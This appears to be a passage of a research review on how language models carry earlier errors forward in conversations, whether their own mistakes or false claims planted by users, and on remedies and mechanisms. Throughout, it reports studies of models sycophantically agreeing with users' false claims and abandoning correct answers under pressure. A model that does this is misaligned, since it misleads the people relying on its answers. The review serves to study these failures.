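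To test whether length alone could explain the errors, the researchers replaced every earlier assistant message before the flagged replies of the three most common types with unrelated text of the same length, either Wikipedia passages or, for the code cases, random Python code. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged none of the 96 new replies. In one reply, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text", as if it had written the filler.

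The result makes length an unlikely explanation, but the flags were bound to become rare, because a model can't carry over an invented fact about a novel from a Wikipedia passage that doesn't mention the novel. Some flags would probably also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history. Counting all errors under both histories would show how much the earlier answers reduced accuracy.

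Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, found a much larger share by looking only at failures. They gave models tasks in which the user either added details over several turns or corrected wrong ones, then asked GPT-4o to explain each wrong final answer. GPT-4o attributed between 70% and 90% of the failures to earlier responses, and the rest to a new mistake in the last turn.

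This does not mean that earlier answers cause most errors in everyday use. Chen and colleagues included only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it had all the information in one message. That excludes most failures due to difficulty and raises the share due to the conversation. The 70% to 90% also includes earlier responses that seemed correct but were misleading given what the user said later. Like Sinha and colleagues' estimates for failed agent runs, the figure comes from reading finished conversations, not from deleting the suspected error to see whether the failure goes away.

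Chen and colleagues' other finding is more informative about the mechanism. The model's final answer usually followed the structure of its previous response closely, about equally often whether the conversation ended in a right or wrong answer. Models seem to build on what they have already written whether or not it is sound, much as they copied both right and wrong injected answers in the repeated-question tests.

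The habit can waste a lot of time when an agent works for hours. Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon and kept written goals and summaries of its progress. False statements about the game sometimes got into these notes, and the agent then pursued impossible or irrelevant goals, often for a long time. Google calls this "context poisoning". The example is an anecdote without a comparison run, but it shows that an error can persist in an agent's notes after the original message is gone.

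### What to keep

The simplest way to remove earlier answers is a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns. It helped Gemma 3 stay accurate for longer in the running-total task. But an error stays in the window until enough turns have passed, and if the model builds on its mistake at each turn, the recent turns will still contain it. A window also deletes the user's earlier messages, so in the snowball problem, a window of one exchange could keep the message about melting but drop the one that gives the target.

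Deleting only the assistant's messages keeps the user's requirements, but it fails when those messages contain information found nowhere else. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested this with agents that resolved customers' phone problems by running diagnostic checks. Three models completed between 68% and 79% of the tasks with the full history. With the assistant's messages deleted, they completed none in 170 runs. The deletion also removed the results of the checks, so the agents repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps.

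Summarizing the model's earlier answers preserves more context than removing them. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a long piece of code and later requested a different function. Given the full history, the model reused the old code and never wrote the new function, but it did write it when given one-sentence summaries instead. The summary mentioned the earlier request but left out the code that the model would otherwise have copied.

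A summary can also keep an error but leave out the working that would reveal it. If the assistant has wrongly said that the snowballs will take three hours, a faithful summary will repeat that figure. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* had a model summarize the history of the 107 split database tasks without asking it to look for errors. Accuracy was 53% in one run and 48% in another, compared with 56% with the full history. The model didn't point out a mistake by the assistant in any of 340 such summaries. Huang and colleagues' better results don't contradict this, since many of their conversations contained no serious error for a summary to preserve.

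When a conversation goes wrong, Laban and colleagues advise users to collect all their requirements into one message and start a new conversation with it. This removes the assistant's errors and keeps the user's information, provided the user checks the message. It works less well when the information is hard to collect, or when useful work exists only in the old conversation.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, compared restarting with nothing to repairing the faulty step. In their main test, Llama 3.1 8B tried to identify something the user had in mind by asking yes-or-no questions, and sometimes misjudged what an answer ruled out. After a first wrong guess, it needed an average of 42 more interactions to finish if it restarted, and eight if it repaired the faulty step. In a second test, the assistant had to learn a user's requirements for things such as hotels,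 and could ask about each one directly. Restarting then took 3.2 interactions and repair took 2.6. Restarting is therefore nearly as good as repair when the user can quickly supply the information again.

### Removing only the faulty part

Ideally, one would delete only the error, and some evidence suggests that there is usually little to delete. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* removed 111 passages, one at a time, from assistant messages in 30 conversations. On average, removing a passage made almost no difference to the final answer. But 16 of the removals raised or lowered accuracy by at least 25 percentage points, compared with about nine expected by chance. A few passages therefore seem to matter a great deal, including some that help the model answer correctly.

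Deciding what to remove is difficult. Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, at each turn, whether GPT-5.2 would do better with or without the assistant's earlier messages. It preserved 99% of the judged performance of the full history and used 87% as many tokens, so it saved some money but didn't improve the answers. It also removed either all of the assistant's messages or none, so it couldn't keep a good draft while removing the mistake next to it.

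The errors can also mislead a model that is asked to do the separating. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, a second model worked out the user's task from the user's messages alone, then compared the assistant's work with that task. Adding this analysis to the conversation raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the selected maths problems from 60% to 80%. When the second model could also see the assistant's messages while working out the task, accuracy was 40%. On code, accuracy fell from 53% to 11%. These were single runs on about 20 tasks each, but the differences are large.

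In the most successful version of the method, when the second model found a problem, the system replaced the whole conversation with the task statement and a short summary of the work that seemed sound, rather than editing out individual errors. On the 107 database tasks, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 56% to 76%, compared with 69% from deleting the assistant's messages. The phone-support agents still did best with the full history.

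Morosini and colleagues' method, called Loci, does look for individual errors. It works on the assistant's record of what the user wants, which it treats as a list of constraints. Suppose that an assistant looking for a flight has recorded "before 6 p.m.", "direct" and "under $300", and the user rejects the only flight that fits. At least one constraint must be wrong. Loci considers every remaining flight and asks which constraints would have to be wrong if that were the one the user wanted. It then gives each constraint i a score

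cᵢ = the sum of b(x) over all flights x that constraint i excludes,

where b(x) is the estimated probability that the user wants flight x. A flight that breaks many constraints gets a low probability, because it would require many mistakes. If four flights remain and are equally likely, three of them breaking only the time limit and one only the price limit, the scores are 0.75 for the time, 0.25 for the price and 0 for "direct". The time is the main suspect.

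Loci removes a constraint if its score is high and checks it with the user if the score is middling. If even the highest score is low, the assistant leaves its record unchanged and continues. In tests with artificial errors, the constraint Loci scored highest was an error 74% of the time at the highest error rate, compared with 63% for the best simpler method. Loci also did better than asking Llama 3.1 8B to find its own mistakes. When both methods checked every suspected error with the user, Loci needed 41% fewer interactions to recover.

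Loci needs a complete list of what the user might want, and it assumes that the user's wishes stay the same and that the checks are reliable. A flight booking or hotel search meets these conditions much better than an essay or a conversation about a medical problem, where nobody can list all the possible answers in advance.

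## Does a falsehood planted by the user have the same effect?

Deleting the assistant's messages leaves the user's messages in the transcript, which can also contain errors. A planted falsehood is a false statement that the user puts into the conversation, by mistake or on purpose. For example, a user might say that a whale swallowed Noah, then ask which biblical character a whale swallowed. The answer is Jonah, and most chatbots will say so if the user hasn't offered an opinion.

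If the model answers "Noah", it may have treated the user's claim as evidence and now favour Noah over Jonah. It may instead still favour Jonah but go along with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Or it may have accepted the claim as a premise of the task, which would be right if the user were writing a novel about Noah and the whale.

Asking again in a new conversation can't tell these explanations apart. The weights haven't changed, so the model would answer "Jonah" in every case. The claim has to stay in the transcript while the researcher changes something else:

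| Change | If the model now favours the claim | If it defers to the user | If it accepted a premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else makes the claim, and the user takes no side | Noah | Jonah | Noah, if the task still takes the claim as given |
| The user asks what the Bible really says | Noah | Probably still Noah | Jonah |

*AssertBench*, a test from 2025, uses part of this approach. It presents each fact twice, with the user calling it true in one version and false in the other, and sorts the results by whether the model judges the fact correctly when asked neutrally. This shows how much the user's framing changes a model's answers about facts it otherwise judges correctly, but it doesn't show why.

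A model can reasonably change its answer somewhat in response to a user's claim, because the claim is evidence. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) points out that a model which adopts a user's correct claim may be updating properly. A model can also change a right answer to "I'm not sure" without adopting the user's falsehood.

Bayes' rule determines how much a user's claim should change the model's confidence in its answer. Suppose the model's odds are 19 to 1 for Jonah over Noah, and a user is three times as likely to say "Noah" if that is the right answer as if it isn't. The odds should fall to 19/3, or about 6 to 1, so the model should still answer "Jonah". It should switch to "Noah" only if the user is more than 19 times as likely to say "Noah" when that is right as when it is wrong. Hearing the claim again from the same user should add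 very little. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises research showing that models move further towards users' beliefs than Bayes' rule allows.

### Agreeing without changing the answer

Early tests measured only the loss of accuracy, which any of the three explanations could produce. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a user's wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2 and the smallest in GPT-4.

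Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because*, tried to distinguish cases where a model only agrees with the user from cases where its answer changes. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and had a simulated user argue for a wrong answer over up to four turns. The user first stated the claim without support, then either repeated it or backed it with false logic, invented credentials or an appeal to emotion. After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again as multiple choice and kept this check out of the conversation history. They counted a reply as sycophancy if the model agreed with the user but still chose the right option in the check. ChatGPT did this at least once in a quarter to a half of the conversations, depending on the set of questions.

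A model counted as misinformed on a question if it chose a wrong option in the check. By the fourth turn, GPT-4 was misinformed on 20.7% of the questions, ChatGPT on 50.1% and Llama 2 7B on 78.2%, all in their 2023 versions. These figures may overstate how often the models came to favour the claim. The user's arguments were still in the transcript during the check, so a model that was just agreeing with the user could have done so there too. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) use the more cautious term "stated belief" in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, which reports persuasion tests on six newer models.

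Repeating the false claim without an argument raised the share of misinformed answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 by a factor of 1.4 to 2 between the first turn and the fourth. Some of that rise comes from the method. A conversation ended at the first wrong choice, so the total could only grow, and each extra check gave the model another chance to answer wrongly. The comparison between kinds of argument doesn't have this problem. False logic misled the models most in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set, and invented credentials did so in the other five. Repetition and emotional appeals were never the most effective. The models were therefore more sensitive to apparent evidence than to insistence, which suggests they weren't only trying to agree with the user.

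Pleasing the user does play a part, however. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge 60 disputes, each in two versions with the same positions but the user on opposite sides. Being a party to a dispute is no evidence of being right, so the verdict should not change. On average, switching the user's side moved GPT-4.1's preference toward the user by 9.34 on a log-odds scale, enough to turn odds of 100 to 1 against a position into roughly 100 to 1 in its favour. Qwen2.5-7B moved even further. In a minority of the disputes, GPT-4.1 leaned against the user.

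Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models still deferred to some extent to the user's false claims when no approval was at stake. The models also revised their answers in response to information from outside sources, and did so more when it seemed better supported. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models have a generally useful habit of updating on what they read, which goes wrong when they give a user's assertion more weight than its evidence deserves. If so, training a model to resist users' false claims could also make it resist their corrections.

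Training can strengthen the social part of this effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training them to be warmer. On ordinary questions, the warmer versions made errors 6.8 percentage points more often. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed emotion. More than half of the gap was therefore present without a planted falsehood.

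A user's slant can also make a question harder for anyone, including people. In *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026), a user's opposing belief about a social situation lowered models' scores by an average of 7.7 points and the score of a human group's majority answer by 3.6 points. If the human drop reflects how much harder the slant makes the question, about half of the models' drop needs another explanation.

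### False passages

Users also paste in articles and search results, which may be wrong without reflecting the user's own opinion. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a very large test of this, MisBench, in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* They altered facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had Llama 3 70B write passages of around 500 words supporting the false versions. They then selected questions that a model could answer correctly by itself and asked them again with one false passage. The models kept their right answer less than 20% of the time.

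Only the passages that contradict a fact outright clearly test whether a model resists a falsehood, and the models did badly on those too. Some of the other passages date the false claim in the future, so a model can't know that it is wrong. Others describe a different person or thing with the same name, and a model that follows such a passage may have taken the question to be about that person or thing.

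When the models were given a true passage alongside the false one, they generally favoured the true one, and larger models did so more strongly. This suggests that the false passage had not replaced the knowledge stored in the models' weights. A question with a single passage resembles a reading exercise, in which the expected answer is the one in the text. When two passages disagree, the model has to choose between them and can use its stored knowledge to do so.

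Peng and colleagues also showed models a false passage and asked whether it was misinformation. On single facts that the models knew, GPT-4o said yes 91% of the time and Llama 3 70B 75%. This suggests that models can often recognise a falsehood that they would use as evidence, but every passage was false, so a model that tended to say yes would score well without recognising the falsehoods. Qwen2.5-3B scored 73% and the larger Qwen2.5-7B only 14%, probably more because they differ in their tendency to say yes than because they differ in knowledge.

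The style of the passage also mattered. Passages written like an encyclopedia or a scientific reference misled models more on questions about a single fact, while news reports and confident language misled them more on questions that required combining two facts. Peng and colleagues rescaled these results to make the contrasts easier to see, so the actual differences may be small.

### Misleading and correcting

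If models accept claims in a conversation regardless of whether they are true, a true claim should correct a wrong answer about as easily as a false claim makes a right answer wrong. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested this with 2,500 multiple-choice questions and four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, received the answers of six simulated peers in lines such as "I choose (C)", and then answered again with its first answer still in the transcript.

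In the baseline condition, three of the six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers in this condition and 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, a rise of 47 points. The models corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers in the baseline condition and 51.5% when all six peers were right, a rise of 19 points. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

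The baseline exaggerates the contrast between how easily a model is misled and how easily it is corrected. It would do so even for a program that always copies the most common answer among its peers. In the baseline condition that answer is right, so the program never abandons a right answer and corrects every wrong one. With six wrong peers it abandons every right answer, a rise of 100 percentage points, but with six right peers it still corrects every wrong one, a rise of zero. By this measure the program is much easier to mislead than to correct, although it follows right and wrong peers equally.

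Comparing the two unanimous conditions with each other avoids the problem:

| Model | Right answers abandoned when all peers are wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all peers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% |

Three of the models were still easier to mislead, by 13 to 21 points. Qwen2.5 7B copied its peers almost every time, like the imaginary program. Qu and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining asymmetry. The questions a model first gets wrong are likely to be harder, and the peers gave no reasoning that might have helped it see why their answer was right.

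Some models also change their answers when asked again, whatever the peers say. When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed about a quarter of their answers. Mistral and Llama changed 44% of theirs, so part of the apparent peer influence on these two models is instability in their answers.

### The user's errors against the model's own

Nam and colleagues directly compared falsehoods planted by the user with errors attributed to the assistant. One wrong suggestion from the user lowered the accuracy of three commercial models by an average of 45% in programming and 39% in geometry. Wrong answers attributed to the assistant, five of them in the programming test, lowered accuracy by 36% in programming and 37% in geometry.

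These figures don't show that the two kinds of error are equally strong, because they compare one false statement by the user with five wrong turns by the assistant. Harm usually grew with the number of assistant errors, so one would probably have done less harm than five. The errors also differ in position, since the user's suggestion is in the message the model is answering and the assistant's errors are in earlier turns.

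Nam and colleagues also report how three small models scored on six multiple-choice tests after three assistant errors and after one user error. Accuracy was lower after the single user error than after the three assistant errors in 13 of the 18 comparisons, though by a point or less in three of them. On school science questions, Qwen2.5 3B scored 87% after three assistant errors and 72% after one user error. But on the GPQA questions, Qwen3 4B scored 17% after three assistant errors and 36% after one user error.

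On matters of opinion, a stance had less effect when it came from the user than when it came from the assistant. Nam and colleagues asked the three commercial models to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor their staff. With nothing earlier in the transcript, fewer than 5% of answers went against a model's usual stance. The share rose to 18% when the user supported the opposite stance, and to 28% when the opposite stance appeared as the assistant's own earlier answer. These questions have no right or wrong answers, so this isn't contamination. Consistency may explain the difference, since an assistant has some reason to stand by a position it has taken and less reason to share the user's.

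The effect also depends on whether the model already has an opinion. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), other language models played users who argued for one side. Weak persuaders moved the assistant nearly as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it started with no opinion, but stronger persuaders did better when it already had one.

A fair comparison of the two speakers needs the same kind of statement from each, equally often and equally close to the question. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, built one from meaningless assignments. The user says, for example, that the cup is red, and the assistant's message says that it is blue. The researchers then ask for the colour of the cup. In other conversations the speakers give different numbers to a letter. Each speaker has the last word equally often, which matters because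 most models favoured whatever came last. With U answers that match the user and A that match the assistant, the bias is

(U − A) / (U + A),

which runs from −1 (always the assistant) to +1 (always the user). The shares that Pan and colleagues report give these scores:

| Model | Numbers | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.70 | +0.86 |
| GPT-5 | −0.12 | +0.71 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +0.15 | +0.47 |
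| Claude Opus 4 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| Grok 3 Mini | −0.02 | −0.27 |

In Pan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the assistant on numbers and strongly towards the user on colours. So even with matched statements, which speaker a model favours can depend on what the conversation is about. They describe GPT-5 as having little or no bias, but that description averages the two tasks.

The cup has no true colour outside the conversation, so a model that sides with the user may only be letting the user decide what the colour is. The test therefore cleanly measures how much weight the model gives each speaker, but it is a poor measure of sycophancy. Further training on two open models supports this distinction. A published method for reducing sycophancy barely changed their bias towards one speaker or the other, though training on people's preferences between replies moved them towards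 the user, and training on worked reasoning moved them towards the assistant. A few hundred training steps on the assignments themselves could shift models in either direction, and the shift carried over to debates about philosophy. Developers can therefore set the balance between the speakers, perhaps without meaning to, and it is likely to vary between models.

Correct suggestions from the user also influence the model. Nam and colleagues showed models correct but unusual programs for five problems, and the models adopted the same approach in 28% of attempts when the user had suggested it and in 20% when it appeared under the assistant's tag. For false statements, studies differ on whether the user's or the assistant's have more effect. Tsui's models often corrected a simple error in the user's message but left the same error uncorrected under their own tag, whereas in most of Nam and colleagues'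 multiple-choice comparisons, one error from the user did more damage than three from the assistant. Tsui's user stated something plainly false that the model could point out, while Nam and colleagues' user offered a possible answer to a question the model still had to solve.

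## Why does a model follow errors that it could recognise?

Models often follow errors that they can recognise in other circumstances. GPT-4 identified most of its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues showed it each claim alone, and the models Tsui tested corrected mistakes in a user's message but not the same mistakes in their own. These models had the knowledge they needed, so an explanation has to account for why they didn't use it.

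There are four main possible explanations. A model may have had too little training in continuing from its own mistakes. It may continue a transcript full of mistakes as a careless writer would. Parts of its network that copy patterns may copy wrong answers along with right ones. Or its internal state may mark an answer as right just after the model writes it, even if the model would reject the same answer in a new conversation.

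### Too little practice with mistakes

In the first stage of training, a language model predicts each token of an existing text, usually one that a person wrote. If it predicts a token wrongly, the next prediction still starts from the real text. Once the model is in use, its own tokens, including wrong ones, become input for later predictions. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) describe how one wrong token could lead to more by making the text unfamiliar to the model, which predicts less accurately on unfamiliar text.

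The same thing can happen to a program that learns to drive by imitating recordings of a good driver. Good drivers stay in their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back into it. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error of a program trained this way can grow with the square of the task's length.

A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose that a learner has a chance e of making a mistake at each of T steps, as long as it has made none before. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most e. In the worst case the learner never gets back on track, so the T − t steps that remain are all mistakes too, and the total cost is 1 + (T − t). Adding this up over every possible step for the first mistake gives

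expected mistakes ≤ e × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = eT(T + 1)/2,

which is of order eT². A learner that recovers at once makes only the mistake itself, so its expected total is eT. If each mistake costs at most u wrong steps before the learner recovers, the total is at most ueT, which still grows only in proportion to the length.

With a 0.1% chance of a mistake per step, the learner that never recovers makes an average of 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, while the one that recovers at once makes an average of 0.1 and 0.2.

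Some tasks really do show this quadratic growth, according to Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In an example they take from earlier work, a learner that errs with probability e after a correct input makes an average of

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)]/(4e) + 1/2

mistakes in T steps, or about 4.7 in 100 steps with the same 0.1% chance. A chain of yes-or-no answers in which each answer depends on the previous one gives exactly this total. One slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip happens to reverse it. Nearly all of these mistakes are inherited errors, and the learner is as reliable at the last step as at the first. Quadratic growth in the number of mistakes is therefore no proof that a learner is making induced errors.

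A learner may also stay well below this upper bound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that total error can grow only in proportion to length under certain conditions. The learner must use the same parameters at every step and train with the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for language models. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation. Human writers don't, since they can continue the same sentence in many ways, and with such experts quadratic growth remains possible. In the paper's simplified test of text generation, length made little difference, though the results were less clear than in its tests on games and simulated walking.

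Direct measurements of how errors accumulate have also disagreed. In one study, Arora and colleagues had a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, continue Wikipedia passages from their first 50 tokens. They measured how far its predictions departed from those of a copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia, which served as a stand-in for an ideal writer. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length. The small model made 61% more errors than it would have without accumulation when it always chose the most likely token, and 39% more when it chose at random according to its probabilities. But the stand-in's predictions may also be unreliable on strange text, because it too learned from text that people wrote.

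*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found only a limited loss, which did not increase as the preceding text got longer. The models it tested could often recover from a distorted opening. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also points to evidence that error rates fall at some points in a sequence, which doesn't fit with errors building up steadily.

A newer result suggests that unfamiliar text can mislead even a stronger model. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model, trained on larger models' solutions, built up errors when it continued from its own text. When the larger models read that text, their predictions also drifted from the ones they made on their own solutions, and the drift grew as the text got longer.

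If exposure bias is the cause, unfamiliar text should make later answers worse whether or not it contains a falsehood. This does not fit the running-total experiment well, because histories of right and wrong totals are both lists of whole numbers in the same format, and can be told apart only by checking the sums. Exposure bias should also affect recent models less, because developers now train them partly on their own output.

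### Continuing as a careless speaker

Language models learn from the text of many writers, some more careful than others. A school essay with three spelling mistakes in its first paragraph will probably have more in the second, and a model that predicts text well has to account for this. If a model treats the assistant's messages in the same way, each error is evidence that the assistant tends to make errors, and the most likely continuation includes another.

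Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for self-conditioning, relating it to in-context learning and to findings that a model's personality can shift over a long conversation. They describe the shift in their task as being towards "a personality that makes errors".

A small example with Bayes' rule shows how strong such an effect could be. Suppose that there are only two kinds of speaker, a careful one who gets 5% of answers wrong and a careless one who gets 50% wrong. Before the conversation starts, the chance that the assistant is careful is 90%. The predicted error rate for its first answer is

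0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 9.5%.

An error is ten times as likely to come from the careless speaker. After one error, the odds therefore change from 9 to 1 in favour of the careful speaker to 10 to 9 in favour of the careless one. The chance that the assistant is careless is now 10/19, or about 53%, and the predicted error rate for the next answer is

0.47 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 29%.

After a second error, the chance that the assistant is careless is 92%, and the predicted error rate is 46%. More errors would bring the predicted error rate closer to 50%, but never above it.

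These numbers are invented to illustrate the idea. They don't describe a measured mechanism, and a model could behave this way without doing any such calculation. But the example does imply that right answers should undo the effect of an error, since the careful speaker is 1.9 times as likely to give one. Four right answers after a single error would bring the predicted error rate back below 9.5%.

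The predicted error rate also depends heavily on the starting odds. If only one speaker in a thousand is careless, it is 5.4% after one error, 9.1% after two and 27.5% after three. Training a model to act as a reliable assistant might have a similar effect to making careless speakers this rare. One error would then raise the error rate only a little, but a run of errors could still raise it a lot.

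Speaker inference also predicts that errors spread from one kind of task to another, because someone who is careless with names is often careless with dates. The code-completion figures from Ding and colleagues can't test this, because they only compare errors of the same type in the existing code and in the model's addition. The figures would be the same if the model copied a programmer's one bad habit without inferring that the programmer was careless in general. Only 26% of the completions with an undefined name came from files that already contained one, so most of these errors must have had another source.

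A user's mistakes, by contrast, should reveal little about how careful the assistant is. But in most of Nam and colleagues' multiple-choice comparisons, one wrong suggestion from the user did more harm than three wrong answers from the assistant. Inferences about how careful the assistant is are therefore unlikely to explain the effect of planted falsehoods, unless models confuse the user with the assistant.

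### Copying patterns from the transcript

Researchers can look for copying directly by examining a model's internal workings. Most language models consist of a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the MLP then processes each token's information separately.

Some attention heads, called induction heads, specialise in continuing patterns. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest form. If the current token has appeared before, the head finds the token that followed it and makes that token more likely to come next. For example, if a transcript contains "Capital: Lyon" and the model has just written "Capital:" again, an induction head would make "Lyon" more likely, whether or not it is the right answer.

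In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied what happens when the pattern is wrong. They gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task, such as sorting sentences by sentiment, followed by a new item to classify. One version had only correct labels, and another had labels that were all wrong in a consistent way, such as "negative" for every positive sentence. The study used 14 sets of real text and 11 models, including GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

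Wrong labels in the examples lowered GPT-J's average accuracy from 65.5% to 37.4%. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples had taught it, so confusion alone doesn't explain the drop. It chose that label twice as often after 40 examples as with no examples.

The researchers then estimated what the model would have answered if it had stopped partway through its layers. They took its internal state at an earlier layer and applied the model's final step, which turns that state into probabilities for the next token. Through the early layers, accuracy was about the same with right and wrong examples. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all the datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with right examples and fall with wrong ones. On all but one dataset, stopping at layer 16 would have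 made the model more accurate with wrong examples than running all its layers.

This suggests that the later layers added the error to a computation that had been on its way to a better answer. To find out which part was responsible, Halawi and colleagues switched off different parts of the later layers in three models. The table gives the average accuracy after consistently wrong examples:

| Model | Full model | Late attention heads off | Late MLPs off | Late layers off entirely |
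|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, switching off the late attention heads recovered about ten points, as much as removing the late layers altogether. Accuracy after correct examples fell by only one point. The effect was smaller in GPT2-XL. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, no change was bigger than the margin of error.

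The researchers also searched GPT-J for attention heads that attended to the labels of similar earlier items. They picked the five strongest, about 1% of the total, using a toy task in which the examples might label vegetables as "sport". Switching off these five heads reduced the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples by 38.9% on average across the 14 real datasets, while switching off five random heads had very little effect. The chosen heads also strongly raised the probability of the wrong label relative to the right one, which is direct evidence that they copy it.

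Consistent wrong labels may amount to a new instruction rather than a series of errors. A person who saw 40 vegetables labelled "sport" might reasonably conclude that "sport" was now the word for vegetables. But accuracy also fell, by about half as much, when the labels were random or only half of them were wrong, and such labels don't define a consistent new meaning. Stopping early helped in these cases too. They are also closer to an ordinary conversation, which usually mixes right and wrong answers. With half of the labels wrong, however, switching off the five heads closed only about 15% of the gap.

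Later studies support parts of this account. Halawi and colleagues report that a follow-up study, which two of them worked on, found the same decline in the late layers of more models, using a different way to read the intermediate states. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that suppressing induction heads raised accuracy when the right label appeared nowhere in the examples, so that the heads had only wrong labels to copy.

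The same heads are useful when the pattern is right, so removing them is not an obvious remedy. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B became worse at picking up new patterns when researchers blocked the links that its induction heads use to find earlier labels. The number of induction heads also depends on the model's design. *Copy-Paste Language Models* tested models with a separate component for copying. These models copied better than standard models, although they had only four induction heads instead of 13 to 15.

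*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that some attention heads in models such as Llama 2 7B copy exact tokens, while others copy the meaning of a word or phrase. Switching off the heads that copy meaning mainly harmed tasks that required looser copying. Such heads could help explain why the solutions that Cheng and colleagues studied resembled an earlier failed attempt without repeating it exactly. But none of these experiments on attention heads used a conversation in which a model read its own wrong answers, so the link to contamination is still an inference.

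### Whether the model registers its answer as wrong

Copying explains how an error can return, but a model could withdraw the error as soon as it has written it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied why models seldom do this. They asked models for a person who met two conditions, such as a politician born in New York City, or for a child of a named parent. They kept wrong answers only if the model's replies to separate questions showed that it had the relevant knowledge. A model might answer "Hillary Clinton" to the politician question, but answer "Chicago" when asked directly where she was born.

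The researchers put each answer back in the assistant's turn without a full stop and let the model continue. They counted a retraction if the model then acknowledged that the answer was wrong or didn't fit the question. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers to the questions about birthplace and profession, Olmo 2 7B retracted 13% and Qwen2.5 7B retracted 11%. The larger Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53%. On the questions about children, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 15%, Olmo 2 7B 1.5% and Qwen2.5 7B 3%. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 46% of its wrong answers when the question began "Can you name", but only 6% when the question ended "Just name one".

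To see what distinguished the retracted answers, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, to separate right from wrong answers on three unrelated sets of general-knowledge questions. They then applied it to the state just after the model's own answer. The probe predicted poorly whether the answer was right, but much better whether the model would retract it. They call what the probe measures the model's "belief". The models mostly retracted answers with a low belief score, and many wrong answers had a high score.

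Belief in this sense is different from confidence. The researchers tried three measures of the model's uncertainty, based on its token probabilities or on how much its answers varied when it was asked again. These measures predicted retractions barely better than chance, scoring between 0.505 and 0.533 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A probe shows only a correlation, so Yang and Jia also changed the belief score, using a technique called steering. They took the average difference between the model's states after right and wrong answers in the general-knowledge sets, and added it to or subtracted it from the state at the last token of a new answer. Steering towards "wrong" made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers, while steering towards "right" reduced retractions almost to zero.

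Steering didn't make the models better at judging their answers. When steered towards "wrong" on the questions about birthplace and profession, Llama 3.1 8B withdrew 93% of its wrong answers. It also withdrew about 87% of its right ones, a rate inferred from the reported figures. This shows that the internal state controls retraction, whether or not the state is accurate.

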